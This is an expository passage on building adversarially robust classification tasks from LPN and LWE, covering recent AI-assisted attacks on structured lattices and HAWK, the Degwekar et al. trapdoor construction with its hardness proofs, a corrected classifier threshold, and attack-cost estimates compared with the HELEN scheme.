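An LWE matrix takes up a lot of space, so practical cryptosystems generate it from far fewer numbers. In the simplest structured version, each column is the previous one shifted down by one place, with the last entry moved to the top and its sign changed, so $(a_0,a_1,a_2,a_3)$ is followed by $(-a_3,a_0,a_1,a_2)$. The first column then determines a whole square block. Lattices built from such blocks are called module lattices, and they underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new American standards for cryptography that should withstand quantum computers.

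On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum attack on them. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased versions of Anthropic's AI model Claude found the attack. For a fixed number of blocks of size $n$, it takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$, whereas researchers had expected exponential time.

The standards survive because they fix the block size at 256, 512 or 1024, which is much too small for the attack to be worthwhile (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). CIRG, a review group of cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations on the smallest parameters. CIRG also reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better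 classical attack on any mainstream lattice cryptosystem. That is some evidence in favour of plain LWE, since Anthropic searched with strong tools. The results are also a reason not to shrink the classification tasks by using structured matrices if the tasks need to stay hard for quantum computers.

A classical attack on structured LWE appeared in the same month. In October an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logical satisfiability problems require fully exponential time. Smart (2026) used this refutation in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, written mainly by ChatGPT, to derive an attack that is slightly faster than exponential for binary secrets and very small errors. The attack relies on a compact encoding of the structured multiplication, and a random matrix with $nm$ independent entries has no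 comparably short description. The attack has no practical effect in any case. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the satisfiability algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

In 2026 an attack found with AI did lead to the withdrawal of a cryptosystem, HAWK, but HAWK's security rested on a different problem from LPN and LWE. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures. It relied on the hardness of lattice isomorphism, the problem of finding the rotation that takes one lattice to another, given a description of each. This problem involves no noisy codeword to decode. On 28 July two researchers at Anthropic, Z. Straznickas and S. A. Weis, published the attack, which they had found with Claude. It reduces recovering a HAWK key to finding shortest vectors in dimension $n/2+1$,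 whereas HAWK's designers had based their estimates on lattices of dimension $2n$. The attack still takes exponential time, but it weakened HAWK enough that the designers withdrew it the next day.

Nothing in the attack on HAWK carries over to LWE. But Saarinen remarked that HAWK's designers already knew most of the attack's ingredients well, so an assumption can look sound only because nobody has yet combined the known tools in the right way. Lattice isomorphism was a fairly new basis for cryptography, whereas researchers have spent decades trying such combinations against LPN and LWE.

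Code-based cryptography also saw a new attack this year. The McEliece cryptosystem publishes the generator matrix of an easily decoded code, disguised to look random. Saarinen lists five structural attacks on such disguises, most of them far too slow for the parameters in use. His own method, which grew out of experiments with AI, recovered the secret keys of several public challenge codes, three of them in under seven minutes on a laptop. These attacks search for hidden structure that a uniformly random code does not have, so they do not affect LPN. They would be a concern for a task whose designer plants a trapdoor in the code, unless the planted code is proven to be indistinguishable from a random one.

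Constructions built on these assumptions fail more often than the assumptions do. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) let AI agents search published cryptographic schemes for errors and broke eight of them, several based on lattices. In every case the fault lay in the construction, "one level above the assumption". Sometimes a public formula exposed a relation the scheme had to hide, and sometimes the noise did not follow the distribution the security proof required.

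## How does a noisy codeword become an example that no learner can classify?

Degwekar and colleagues use one short construction for all the classification tasks they build from the noisy codewords of LPN or LWE. They pick a random linear code $C$ with generator matrix $A$. An input of class 0 is a random codeword, and an input of class 1 is a random codeword plus a fixed vector, called the shift. The adversary adds random noise to inputs of either class.

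For LPN the shift is the all-ones vector $\mathbf 1$, so class 1 consists of codewords with every bit reversed:

$$D_0:\ sA\qquad\qquad D_1:\ sA+\mathbf 1 .$$

The whole task uses one matrix $A$, but each input has its own random secret $s$. The LWE version works modulo $q$ and adds about $q/2$ to every coordinate.

### A toy code

Take the code of length 9 with the four codewords in the left column. Reversing every bit gives the right column.

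| Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|
| 000000000 | 111111111 |
| 111000111 | 000111000 |
| 000111111 | 111000000 |
| 111111000 | 000000111 |

Each of the eight strings consists of three blocks of three equal bits. In class 0 the number of blocks of ones is even, and in class 1 it is odd. Changing a string's class requires flipping at least one whole block, so the classes are at distance 3. After a single flip, taking the majority in each block recovers the original string, so a classifier that does this is robust with radius 1. No classifier is robust with radius 2, because 000000011 is two flips away from 000000000, which is in class 0, and one flip away from 000000111, which is in class 1.

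A simpler classifier reads only bits 1, 4 and 7, one from each block, and outputs their parity. It is always right on clean inputs. But if bit 4 of 111000111 flips, the string becomes 111100111, so the classifier reads 1, 1 and 1 and outputs 1 instead of 0. A flip at a random position causes an error a third of the time.

The two classes are also far apart when the code is large and random. The difference between a codeword and a shifted codeword is itself a shifted codeword, so the distance between the classes is the smallest number of ones in any shifted codeword. Let $A$ have $n=1000$ rows and $m=8n=8000$ columns. Apart from the all-ones vector, each of the $2^{1000}$ shifted codewords is a uniformly random string, so it has 1600 ones or fewer with probability below $2^{-2200}$. The probability that at least one shifted codeword has so few ones is therefore below $2^{-1200}$. So an unbounded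 classifier that searches for the nearest string in either class is almost certainly robust with radius 800, a tenth of the input's length.

The construction uses the all-ones vector because of this distance. The hardness proof would work with any fixed shift, but a shift of 100000000 would put the classes one bit flip apart, and then no classifier could be robust, even with unlimited computation.

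### Learning from clean samples

The learner does not know the code, but its samples from class 0 are codewords. With $n+20$ random codewords, the probability that they fail to span the whole code is less than one in a million. The learner then looks for a vector $h$ that satisfies

$$h\cdot c=0\ \text{ for every sampled codeword } c,\qquad h\cdot\mathbf 1=1 .$$

The equations on the left make $h$ a parity check, and the one on the right gives it an odd number of ones. Since $h\cdot(c+\mathbf 1)=0+1$, the classifier that outputs $h\cdot x$ correctly labels every clean input in both classes. All the equations are linear, so Gaussian elimination finds $h$ unless $\mathbf 1$ is a codeword, in which case no solution exists.

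In the toy code, suppose that the learner has seen 111000111 and 000111111. The equations are

$$\begin{aligned}h_1+h_2+h_3+h_7+h_8+h_9&=0\\ h_4+h_5+h_6+h_7+h_8+h_9&=0\\ h_1+h_2+\dots+h_9&=1 .\end{aligned}$$

Adding the second equation to the third gives $h_1+h_2+h_3=1$, and in the same way each of the other two blocks must sum to 1. Elimination sets the remaining free unknowns to 0, which gives $h=100100100$, the parity of bits 1, 4 and 7.

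The learner can do more than classify. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) distinguished learning a generator, which turns random bits into fresh samples, from learning an evaluator, which computes the probability of any given string. They proved that an efficient learner can obtain both, without any error, when every output bit is a parity of hidden random bits, as in a random codeword.

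Their algorithm goes through the positions from left to right and checks whether each bit is a fixed sum of earlier ones. In the toy code, bit 1 is a coin flip, and bits 2 and 3 equal it. Bit 4 is another coin flip, bits 5 and 6 equal it, and bits 7 to 9 equal the sum of bits 1 and 4. Following this recipe with new coin flips generates codewords. The recipe also gives the learner the probability of any string, which is $2^{-2}=1/4$ if the string fits the recipe, because there are two coin flips, and 0 otherwise. For class 1, the learner also reverses all the bits.

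Learning both a generator and an evaluator is a stronger result than learning just one, since neither implies the other. Kearns and colleagues gave an example where learning a generator is easy but learning an evaluator is infeasible, and Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* gave an example of the reverse. Degwekar and colleagues care about this because they want to separate the difficulty of robust classification from the difficulty of learning the data. Their task built from a pseudorandom function does not separate them, because a learner cannot produce convincing new samples of that task. In the codeword task, the learner learns both clean distributions completely.

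### What noise does to a parity check

Now let the adversary add a noise vector $e$. Only the noise can make a parity check go wrong, so $h$ gives the right class exactly when $h\cdot e=0$, which means that an even number of flips fall on its ones. Suppose that $h$ has $w$ ones and that each bit flips independently with probability $\eta$. It helps to write the outcome as a sign:

$$(-1)^{h\cdot e}=\prod_{i\,:\,h_i=1}(-1)^{e_i}.$$

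Each factor is $+1$ with probability $1-\eta$ and $-1$ with probability $\eta$, so its average is $1-2\eta$. The flips are independent, and the average of the product is therefore the product of the averages:

$$\Pr[h\cdot e=0]-\Pr[h\cdot e=1]=(1-2\eta)^w .$$

This difference is the bias of the check. A check with bias 1 is always right, and one with bias 0 is no better than a coin flip. The formula is equivalent to the earlier one for sums of noisy equations, which Blum, Kalai and Wasserman prove by induction in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2018 version).

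An odd check chosen at random has about $m/2$ ones. With $m=8000$ and $\eta=0.1$, its bias is $0.8^{4000}$, or about $10^{-388}$. Elimination produces a check with a somewhat larger bias, because it uses at most $n+1$ positions and puts ones in about half of them. With $n=1000$, the check has about 500 ones, and its bias is still only about $3\cdot10^{-49}$.

Searching for a sparser check would not help the learner at these parameters, even if the search were unlimited. To keep a bias of one in a thousand at this noise rate, a check can have at most 30 ones. More generally, *Lossy Cryptography from Code-Based Assumptions* (2024) points out that a check is useful only if its number of ones is at most of order $\log n/\eta$. A random code of the size considered here almost certainly has no check with fewer than 130 ones, and at 130 the bias is only about $2.5\cdot10^{-13}$.

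Many weak checks might still add up to a strong classifier. In the toy code they do. The checks on bits 1, 4 and 7, on bits 2, 5 and 8, and on bits 3, 6 and 9 have no position in common, so a single flip spoils only one of them and the majority is right. (Sparse checks of a large code can serve as a trapdoor in a similar way.)

Without sparse checks, the number of checks required is about one over the square of the bias, according to *Statistical Decoding 2.0* (Carrier, Debris-Alazard and colleagues, 2022). For a bias of $2.5\cdot10^{-13}$, that is more than $10^{25}$ checks. Debris-Alazard and Tillich (2017) had proved in *Statistical Decoding* that majority voting of this kind can never beat Prange's method at the noise rate where decoding is hardest. Carrier and colleagues improved on the voting by using each check to get information about many noise bits together. Their method still takes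 exponential time, but at that noise rate it beats all the descendants of Prange's algorithm when $n/m$ is below 0.3, which includes the ratio of 1/8 used here.

In *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing*, Bogdanov, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) gave an unconditional proof of hardness for one large group of classifiers. These classifiers apply a list of parity checks, count how many fail, and compare the count with a threshold. The list may come from unlimited computation on the code, but its length must be polynomial. For most codes that are much longer than their dimension $n$, no such classifier separates noisy codewords from random strings once the noise rate is well above $\log^2 n/n$.

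The bias formula also covers most attacks on LPN, including several that do not look like parity checks. *Correlated Pseudorandomness from the Hardness of Quasi-Abelian Decoding* (2023) describes a general form of attack called the linear test. An attacker with unlimited time studies the code and picks one linear function before the noise is drawn. The attack succeeds if the function's value is noticeably biased. Gaussian elimination, Prange's method and the methods derived from it, and the block-cancelling algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman are all linear tests. According to *Lossy Cryptography from Code-Based Assumptions*, the only known cases where linear tests fail and some other attack succeeds involve codes with algebraic structure.

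All of this is evidence that LPN is hard, but it does not prove that every classifier will fail. A neural network does not have to compute parity checks, and nobody can examine every possible program to find why it fails.

### The hardness proof

The proof avoids this problem by treating the classifier as a black box. Let $r$ be a uniformly random string of $m$ bits. Then

$$sA+e\ \approx\ r\ =\ r+\mathbf 1\ \approx\ sA+e+\mathbf 1 ,$$

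where $\approx$ means computationally indistinguishable, even for an algorithm that knows $A$, and $=$ means that the two distributions are identical. The left end is a perturbed input of class 0. The right end is a perturbed input of class 1, because it makes no difference whether the shift or the noise comes first. The chain has three links:

1. $sA+e\approx r$. This is the LPN assumption.
2. $r=r+\mathbf 1$. Reversing every bit pairs each string with exactly one other, so a uniformly random string stays uniformly random. This link needs no assumption and holds against unbounded algorithms as well.
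3. $r+\mathbf 1\approx sA+e+\mathbf 1$. This is LPN again. If an efficient test could tell these two apart, anyone could break the assumption by reversing all the bits of a string and then running the test.

Suppose that an efficient classifier $R$ labels 51% of the perturbed inputs correctly. Then it outputs 1 more often on class 1 than on class 0, by two percentage points. The frequency with which it outputs 1 on uniformly random strings must therefore differ by at least one percentage point from its frequency on one of the two classes. So $R$ distinguishes noisy codewords from random strings, perhaps after every input bit is flipped, which contradicts the LPN assumption. In general, if no efficient test distinguishes noisy codewords from random strings by more than $\delta$, no efficient classifier is right with probability above $\tfrac12+\delta$.

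The classifier comes from a learner, so the proof must also cover training. Suppose an efficient learner regularly produced classifiers with 51% accuracy on perturbed inputs. An attacker trying to break LPN receives a matrix $A$ and a string $y$. The attacker can generate training data from $A$ alone by multiplying it by random secrets and flipping the bits of half the results. They then train the learner on these data and apply the resulting classifier to $y$. This would break LPN efficiently, so if LPN is hard, no such learner exists.

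By this argument, giving the learner more training data, or even the matrix $A$ itself, would not help. Adversarial training, in which the learner trains on perturbed inputs with their correct labels, does not help either, because the learner can already make as many such examples as it likes. It can generate clean samples, and the adversary's procedure is public. Only information that the learner cannot efficiently compute from $A$, such as a trapdoor, could help.

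The adversary in this proof chooses its noise at random and in advance, without using the classifier, the input or the label. It is therefore universal in the strict sense that the definition of hardness requires. Ordinary random noise is enough to defeat efficient learners on this task, without a search for a worst case.

The adversary must stay within the radius, so Degwekar and colleagues let it flip exactly $t$ randomly chosen bits, whereas LPN noise usually flips each bit independently. They describe the two versions as equivalent, and *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) also uses them interchangeably. The difference can matter on a small code. In the toy code, every string of class 0 has an even number of ones and every string of class 1 has an odd number. If the adversary always flips exactly one bit, a classifier can be right every time by answering class 1 when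 the number of ones is even and class 0 when it is odd. This trick fails on a large random code, because the chance that all codewords have an even number of ones is only $2^{-n}$.

The adversary can also flip bits independently and still stay within the radius. With 8000 bits and a radius of 800, it can flip each bit with probability 0.08, or 640 flips on average. If the count exceeds 800, it leaves the input unchanged. That happens on fewer than one input in a billion, and the probability shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows with the rates held fixed.

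### Noise on inputs and noise on labels

"Learning parity with noise" usually refers to a different learning problem from the one in this task. In that problem, which *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* follows, the learner tries to work out a single hidden secret $s$ from training examples. Each example is a random vector $a$ whose label is the parity $a\cdot s$, flipped with probability $\eta$.

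The formulas are the same, but their parts play different roles. In the usual reading, each column of $A$ is an example and each bit of $sA+e$ is its label, so with $m=8000$ the noisy string labels 8000 training examples. In the classification task, the same 8000 bits form one input, whose class the classifier has to guess. The training inputs are all clean and correctly labeled, and noise appears only when somebody uses the finished classifier. The learner doesn't know the code at first but finds it easily. The secret changes with every input, so learning about one secret doesn't help with the next.

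This difference rules out the standard remedy for wrong labels, which is to collect more examples until the errors average out. A classifier gets only $m$ noisy equations about each secret, because each input has a new secret.

Kearns and colleagues had used label noise to make a simple distribution hard to learn. Each of their samples is a string of random bits followed by the parity of a hidden subset of those bits. Without noise, their algorithm learns an exact evaluator. If the last bit is wrong with a constant probability, no efficient learner can find a good evaluator, assuming that noisy parities are hard to learn. A good evaluator would show which value of the last bit is more probable, and that would reveal the parity. The noise in their example is in the training data and prevents the learner from obtaining the evaluator. In the codeword task, the learner does obtain exact evaluators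 for both classes, but a perturbed input is almost never a codeword or a shifted codeword, so both evaluators give it probability 0.

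## How can LPN give a robust classifier that exists but cannot be learned?

A random code of the kind used so far has no parity checks sparse enough to work despite the noise, so nobody knows an efficient robust classifier for it. But whoever builds the task can choose a code that does have sparse checks. Degwekar and colleagues choose one that still looks random, which makes the sparse checks the task's trapdoor.

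### Voting with sparse checks

The toy code already has a classifier of this type. Write its three disjoint checks as the rows of a matrix:

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1&0&0&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0&1&0&0&1&0\\0&0&1&0&0&1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For an input $y$, the vector $Ey$ lists the outcomes of the three checks. A clean input of class 0 gives 000, and a clean input of class 1 gives 111 because reversing every bit changes the parity of any three bits. The classifier answers 1 if most entries of $Ey$ are ones.

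If bit 4 of 111000111 flips, the string becomes 111100111. The outcomes become 100, and the classifier still answers 0. If bit 2 of 000111000 flips, the outcomes become 101, and the classifier still answers 1.

The method relies on two properties of $E$. Every row has an odd number of ones, so moving from class 0 to class 1 reverses every outcome. Every column has few ones, so a flipped input bit changes few outcomes. In general, let $E$ have $n$ rows, all of them parity checks with an odd number of ones, and let no column have more than $c$ ones. Then $\varepsilon$ flips change at most $c\,\varepsilon$ outcomes, and the count gives the right class whenever

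$$c\,\varepsilon<\frac n2 .$$

This holds for every input and every choice of flips, even if whoever chooses the flips knows $E$. A single sparse check may do well against random noise, but anyone who knows where its ones are can reverse its answer with one flip.

In the toy code, a learner can easily find the sparse checks by going through all 128 parity checks. A large code has far too many checks for that, but there must also be no faster way to find the sparse ones.

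### Hiding the checks

Degwekar and colleagues hide them with a procedure they call LPNTrapSamp:

1. Draw a uniformly random matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $8n$ columns, and a uniformly random $n\times n$ matrix $S$.
2. Draw a matrix $E$ with $n$ rows and $8n$ columns. Each row has ones in exactly $t$ randomly chosen positions, where $t$ is odd and of order $\sqrt n$.
3. Output $E$ as the trapdoor, together with the matrix

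$$H=\begin{pmatrix}A\\ SA+E\end{pmatrix}.$$

The code is now defined by its parity-check matrix $H$, whereas the earlier task used a generator matrix $A$. Class 0 consists of all $8n$-bit strings $y$ with $Hy=0$, and class 1 consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. Since $H$ has $2n$ rows, the code has about $2^{6n}$ codewords, compared with $2^n$ before.

Every row of $E$ is a parity check of this code. The $i$-th row of the lower half of $H$ is $s_iA+e_i$, where $s_i$ and $e_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $S$ and $E$. Adding the rows of $A$ that $s_i$ selects cancels $s_iA$ and leaves $e_i$. All the rows in this sum give zero on every codeword, so $e_i$ does too.

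Here is a small case with two rows in $A$ and one hidden check, 100100100. Let the rows of $A$ be 110100101 and 011010110, and let $S$ select both. Their sum is 101110011, and adding the hidden check gives 001010111. The matrix $H$ therefore has the rows

$$110100101,\qquad 011010110,\qquad 001010111 .$$

None of the three rows resembles the hidden check, but their sum is 100100100. Three rows have only seven nonempty subsets, so anyone can find the check by trying every sum. With $n=3600$, $H$ has 7200 rows and about $2^{7200}$ sums, which is too many to try.

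Learning to classify clean inputs and generate new ones works as before, except that the learner needs slightly more than $6n$ codewords to span the larger code. Elimination then finds a parity check with an odd number of ones. Such a check always exists in this task, because every row of $E$ is one, but the check elimination finds will almost certainly be dense.

### Why the code looks random

Each row in the lower half of $H$ is a codeword of the code that $A$ generates, with $t$ random bit flips. An attacker on LPN receives exactly this, so the LPN assumption implies that any one of these rows looks random to someone who knows $A$. However, the proof has to cover all $n$ rows together.

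The proof replaces rows one at a time. Let $H_0$ be the real matrix, and let $H_i$ be the same matrix with the first $i$ rows of its lower half replaced by uniformly random strings. Then $H_n$ is uniformly random. Suppose an efficient test accepts $H_0$ and $H_n$ with probabilities that differ by $\delta$. Since $n$ replacements turn $H_0$ into $H_n$, the probabilities for $H_{i-1}$ and $H_i$ differ by at least $\delta/n$ for at least one $i$.

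An attacker can turn this into an attack on LPN. Given $A$ and a string $y$, the attacker builds a matrix with $A$ on top, $i-1$ random rows below it, then $y$, then $n-i$ noisy codewords, which the attacker can make from $A$ by choosing the secrets and flips. If $y$ is a noisy codeword, the matrix is distributed like $H_{i-1}$, and if $y$ is random, it is distributed like $H_i$. Running the test on this matrix therefore breaks LPN with advantage $\delta/n$. For $n=3600$, a test that distinguishes $H$ from a random matrix with advantage 0.36 would give an attack on LPN with advantage 0.0001. Dividing by $n$ cannot make a non-negligible advantage negligible, so if LPN is hard, $H$ is computationally indistinguishable from a random matrix.

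An unbounded algorithm could distinguish $H$ from a uniformly random matrix. For $n=3600$ and $t=19$, the chance that a uniformly random matrix has any sum of rows with exactly 19 ones is below $2^{-21000}$, whereas $H$ has thousands of such sums. Degwekar and colleagues write that they do not know how to draw a uniform matrix together with such a trapdoor. At these sizes it is impossible, because almost no matrix has one.

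### The classifier and its threshold

Theorem 5.7 in their paper fixes the parameters. Inputs have $8n$ bits, each row of $E$ has

$$t=2\left\lfloor\frac{\sqrt n}{6}\right\rfloor-1$$

ones, and the radius is $\varepsilon=\lfloor\sqrt n\rfloor$. The formula makes $t$ odd and slightly less than $\sqrt n/3$.

Let $\tilde y$ be an input after at most $\varepsilon$ flips, and let $e$ be the vector of flips. For class 0, $E\tilde y=Ee$, because the codeword drops out. If no column of $E$ has more than $t$ ones, then $Ee$ has at most

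$$t\,\varepsilon\le\frac{\sqrt n}{3}\cdot\sqrt n=\frac n3$$

ones. For class 1 the outcomes are the opposite of those for class 0 with the same flips, so at most $n/3$ of them are 0 and at least $2n/3$ are 1. A classifier that compares the number of ones with $n/2$ is therefore always right.

The paper prints the classifier's threshold as $n$, but it should be $n/2$. The printed classifier outputs 0 if $E\tilde y$ has at most $n$ ones, and 1 otherwise. Since $E\tilde y$ has only $n$ entries, this classifier outputs 0 on every input. The printed proof counts at least $2n-n/3$ ones for class 1, as though $E\tilde y$ had $2n$ entries, but $2n$ is the number of rows of $H$, and $E$ has only $n$ rows. Changing the threshold to $n/2$ repairs the proof and leaves the task, the radius and the hardness argument unchanged.

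With the corrected threshold, the numbers at two sizes are:

| | $n=3600$ | $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in an input | 28,800 | 8,000,000 |
| Ones in each hidden check ($t$) | 19 | 331 |
| Radius | 60 | 1000 |
| Most ones in $E\tilde y$, class 0 | 1140 | 331,000 |
| Fewest ones in $E\tilde y$, class 1 | 2460 | 669,000 |
| Threshold | 1800 | 500,000 |

The argument assumed that no column of $E$ has more than $t$ ones. The average column has only $t/8$, since the $nt$ ones in the matrix are spread over $8n$ columns. Degwekar and colleagues bound the probability that some column exceeds $t$ by

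$$8n\cdot e^{-7t/24},$$

which is negligible for large $n$. At $n=3600$ the formula gives about 113, so as a bound on a probability it is useless there. The true probability at that size is about 4 in 100 million. Whoever builds the task can in any case count the ones in each column and draw a new $E$ if one has too many.

The limit of 1140 ones is also very conservative. At $n=3600$ an average column has 2.4 ones and the heaviest usually has about eleven. So 60 random flips change at most about 140 outcomes on average, and someone who knew $E$ and chose the worst 60 positions could change at most about 660. The classifier would tolerate considerably more than 60 flips.

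The efficient classifier is still far from the best possible one. An unbounded search for the nearest string would tolerate roughly $n/6$ flips. At $n=1{,}000{,}000$ that is more than 160,000 flips, while the efficient classifier tolerates 1000. Degwekar and colleagues do not find such a gap surprising, because a random linear code is harder to decode than one designed for decoding. The repaired Blum-Blum-Shub task has no comparable gap, but it needs a label bit.

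### Why no learner can find a robust classifier

The adversary flips $t$ random bits, about a third of the number the radius allows. Degwekar and colleagues even give the learner the matrix $H$, from which it can generate any number of clean samples. The proof uses LPN twice.

Suppose that an efficient learner labels 51% of the perturbed inputs correctly.

The first step replaces $H$ with a uniformly random matrix $H'$ of the same size. The learner must still be right about 51% of the time. Otherwise, one could distinguish $H$ from a random matrix by solving $Hy=0$ for a random codeword, flipping all its bits if a coin lands heads, adding the noise, running the learner, and checking whether its answer matches the coin. This test is efficient and does not use $E$, and the previous argument showed that no such test exists if LPN is hard. Replacing the matrix removes the sparse checks, and with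 them the robust classifier, but it does not noticeably change the learner's accuracy because the learner never had the checks.

The second step replaces the noisy codeword with a uniformly random string. The code is now random, so this is the LPN problem for a code of dimension $6n$. LPN usually starts from a random generator matrix, but this code has a random parity-check matrix. Zémor (2016) points out in *Notes on Alekhnovich’s cryptosystems* that the two ways of choosing a code are indistinguishable, since a random matrix of either shape almost always has full rank. The learner must therefore still be correct about 51% of the time. But reversing the bits of a random string leaves it random, as in the earlier proof, so every learner is now correct exactly half the time. This contradiction shows that the original learner cannot exist.

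Degwekar and colleagues describe this as the security proof of Alekhnovich's public-key encryption scheme, with a classifier in place of an eavesdropper. In the version Zémor explains, the secret key is a single sparse row.

Both steps need LPN to be hard at a noise rate of about $1/(24\sqrt n)$. At $n=1{,}000{,}000$, the adversary flips only about one bit in 24,000. Until recently, there was little theoretical evidence that LPN is hard at such low noise. For LWE, proofs show that random instances are at least as hard as the worst cases of certain lattice problems. The corresponding proofs for LPN covered only noise rates close to one half, where no sparse check of useful size would still work.

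In June 2026 Aggarwal and colleagues proved the first result of this type for noise rates such as $1/\sqrt n$. They show that an efficient LPN solver would yield a pair of efficient algorithms. For every binary matrix of a suitable shape, either the first algorithm corrects random noise in the code generated by the matrix, or the second recognises noisy codewords of the dual code, which consists of the parity checks. LPN is therefore hard at this noise rate if no such pair exists. This is weaker evidence than LWE has, because the non-existence of such a pair is a new assumption that, to their knowledge, nobody has studied independently. They do note that no known result shows that decoding a code becomes easier when decoding its dual becomes harder, or the reverse.

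### How large does the task have to be?

The theorem is asymptotic in $n$, and Degwekar and colleagues do not estimate how much computation an attack needs at any particular size. Information-set decoding, the family of attacks that began with Prange, gives a rough estimate.

A learner that has worked out the code knows all the sums of rows of $H$, and wants one that is sparse. It picks $2n-1$ of the $8n$ positions at random and looks for a nonzero sum of rows that is zero in all of them. Linear algebra always finds one, because there are $2n$ rows to combine and only $2n-1$ conditions. If a hidden row happens to be zero in all the chosen positions, it is among the solutions. The chosen positions make up a quarter of the total, so a row with $t$ ones avoids them with probability about $(3/4)^t$. With $n$ hidden rows to hit, the learner needs about

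$$\frac{(4/3)^t}{n}$$

rounds to find the first.

At $n=3600$ the task is easy. Since $(4/3)^{19}$ is about 237, a single round should recover about 15 of the 3600 hidden rows. An ordinary computer can do the elimination, and a few thousand rounds would recover nearly all of $E$, which is the robust classifier.

The learner needs only one hidden row to defeat the proof's adversary. When $t$ random bits flip, a check with $t$ ones fails with probability about $t^2/8n$, or one time in 72 for large $n$. A learner with one such row therefore labels more than 98% of the perturbed inputs correctly. This accuracy is enough to violate the definition of hardness, even though one well-placed flip would still make the classifier err.

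At $n=1{,}000{,}000$ and $t=331$, finding the first row takes about $2^{117}$ rounds. Each round solves a system with two million unknowns, which takes on the order of $10^{19}$ bit operations by ordinary elimination. An attacker who reads many candidates off each elimination needs about $2^{111}$ eliminations. Decoding a perturbed input directly would take far more work, because the attacker would need $6n$ positions without a single flip and would have to try about $4^{331}=2^{662}$ sets of positions to find them.

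So the task can be hard in practice, but it is very large. Each input takes up a megabyte, and a learner needs at least six million samples, or six terabytes, just to classify clean inputs. The matrix $H$ takes up two terabytes, but the robust classifier needs only the positions of the ones in $E$, which fit into about a gigabyte. At this size, the classifier withstands 1000 flips among the eight million bits of each input.

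These figures assume that the learner has only samples. In the proof, it also receives $H$, which matters at a fixed size. If $H$ is given exactly as LPNTrapSamp outputs it, the learner knows that the top half is $A$ and that each lower row is a noisy codeword of the code that $A$ generates. It can then pick $n$ positions, assume that a row has no flips there, and solve for the secret. These positions are an eighth of the total, so a hidden row has no flips in them with probability $(7/8)^t$, and the number of rounds falls to about $(8/7)^t/n$. At $n=1{,}000{,}000$ that is only about $2^{44}$ rounds, though each round is still a very large elimination.

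A learner with samples cannot simply do the same. It can compute the set of all sums of rows of $H$ from the codewords, but it has no obvious way to tell which of them came from $A$. The two attacks need different numbers of rounds, but this does not affect the theorem, because both numbers grow faster than any polynomial. However, when $n$ is a million, the proof guarantees much less hardness than the best known attack on the task would suggest. For the easier attack to need $2^{117}$ rounds as well, $n$ would have to be about 4.7 million and the inputs 38 million bits long.

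### Comparison with encryption schemes

Cryptographers have made more careful estimates for encryption schemes that hide a sparse check. *HELEN*, by Duc and Vaudenay, describes one that closely resembles the classification task. The public key is a generator matrix of a code with a secret sparse parity check that has an odd number of ones. The sender encrypts a 0 by adding noise to a random codeword, and encrypts a 1 by also reversing every bit. The recipient decrypts the bit by applying the secret check. Since the encrypted bit is a perturbed input of the classification task, decrypting it is the same as classifying that input.

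For a security level of $2^{80}$ operations, Duc and Vaudenay propose that HELEN use strings of 28,000 bits, a secret check with 35 ones and a noise rate of 0.01. The classification task at $n=3600$ has inputs of almost the same length, but a single round is enough to break it. For an attack to need $2^{80}$ rounds, $n$ must be about 520,000, which makes the inputs roughly 150 times as long as HELEN's strings.

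One reason is that HELEN's code has dimension 5600, a fifth of its length, so its parity checks form a space of dimension 22,400. An attacker looking for the secret check has to guess four fifths of the positions where it is zero, and each additional 1 in the check multiplies the work by 5. In the classification task, each additional 1 multiplies it by only 4/3. The same simple count gives $5^{35}$, or about $2^{81}$, rounds for HELEN. Duc and Vaudenay use a lower bound for refined versions of the attack and get $2^{80.5}$ bit operations. The refinements may therefore save the work of the eliminations, but the bound does not allow them to save much more.

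The other reason is that HELEN only has to handle random noise. With 35 ones and a noise rate of 0.01, the secret check gives the wrong bit about a quarter of the time, so Duc and Vaudenay protect the message with an ordinary error-correcting code across many encrypted bits. A classifier has only one input and must classify it correctly for every choice of flips. It therefore needs to take a majority vote over many checks, each sparse enough that 1000 flips cannot corrupt most of them.

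HELEN also hides its check differently. Duc and Vaudenay first choose the sparse check and then draw a random matrix whose rows all satisfy it. They prove that this matrix is statistically close to a random matrix that happens to have a sparse check. They must also assume that no efficient algorithm can detect whether a random-looking code has such a check. LPNTrapSamp does not need this extra assumption because the hidden rows are themselves the noise in an LPN problem.

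All these constructions limit the number of ones in a hidden check in the same way. If a check has $t$ ones and the noise also flips $t$ of $8n$ bits, the bias of the check is about $e^{-t^2/4n}$. When $t$ is much larger than $\sqrt n$, the bias vanishes and the trapdoor stops working. So $t$ can only be of order $\sqrt n$, and an attack that guesses where the ones are not takes time $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$. *Post-Quantum Cryptography from Quantum Stabilizer Decoding* (2026) gives the same noise limit and attack time for encryption schemes of Alekhnovich's type. *On Public Key Encryption from Noisy Codewords* states the limit in terms of size: to resist attacks that take time $2^\lambda$, such a scheme needs keys and ciphertexts of order $\lambda^2$ bits, even to encrypt a single bit. In the classification task, likewise, increasing $n$ from one million to four million roughly doubles the exponent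 of the attack time, from $2^{117}$ rounds to $2^{254}$.

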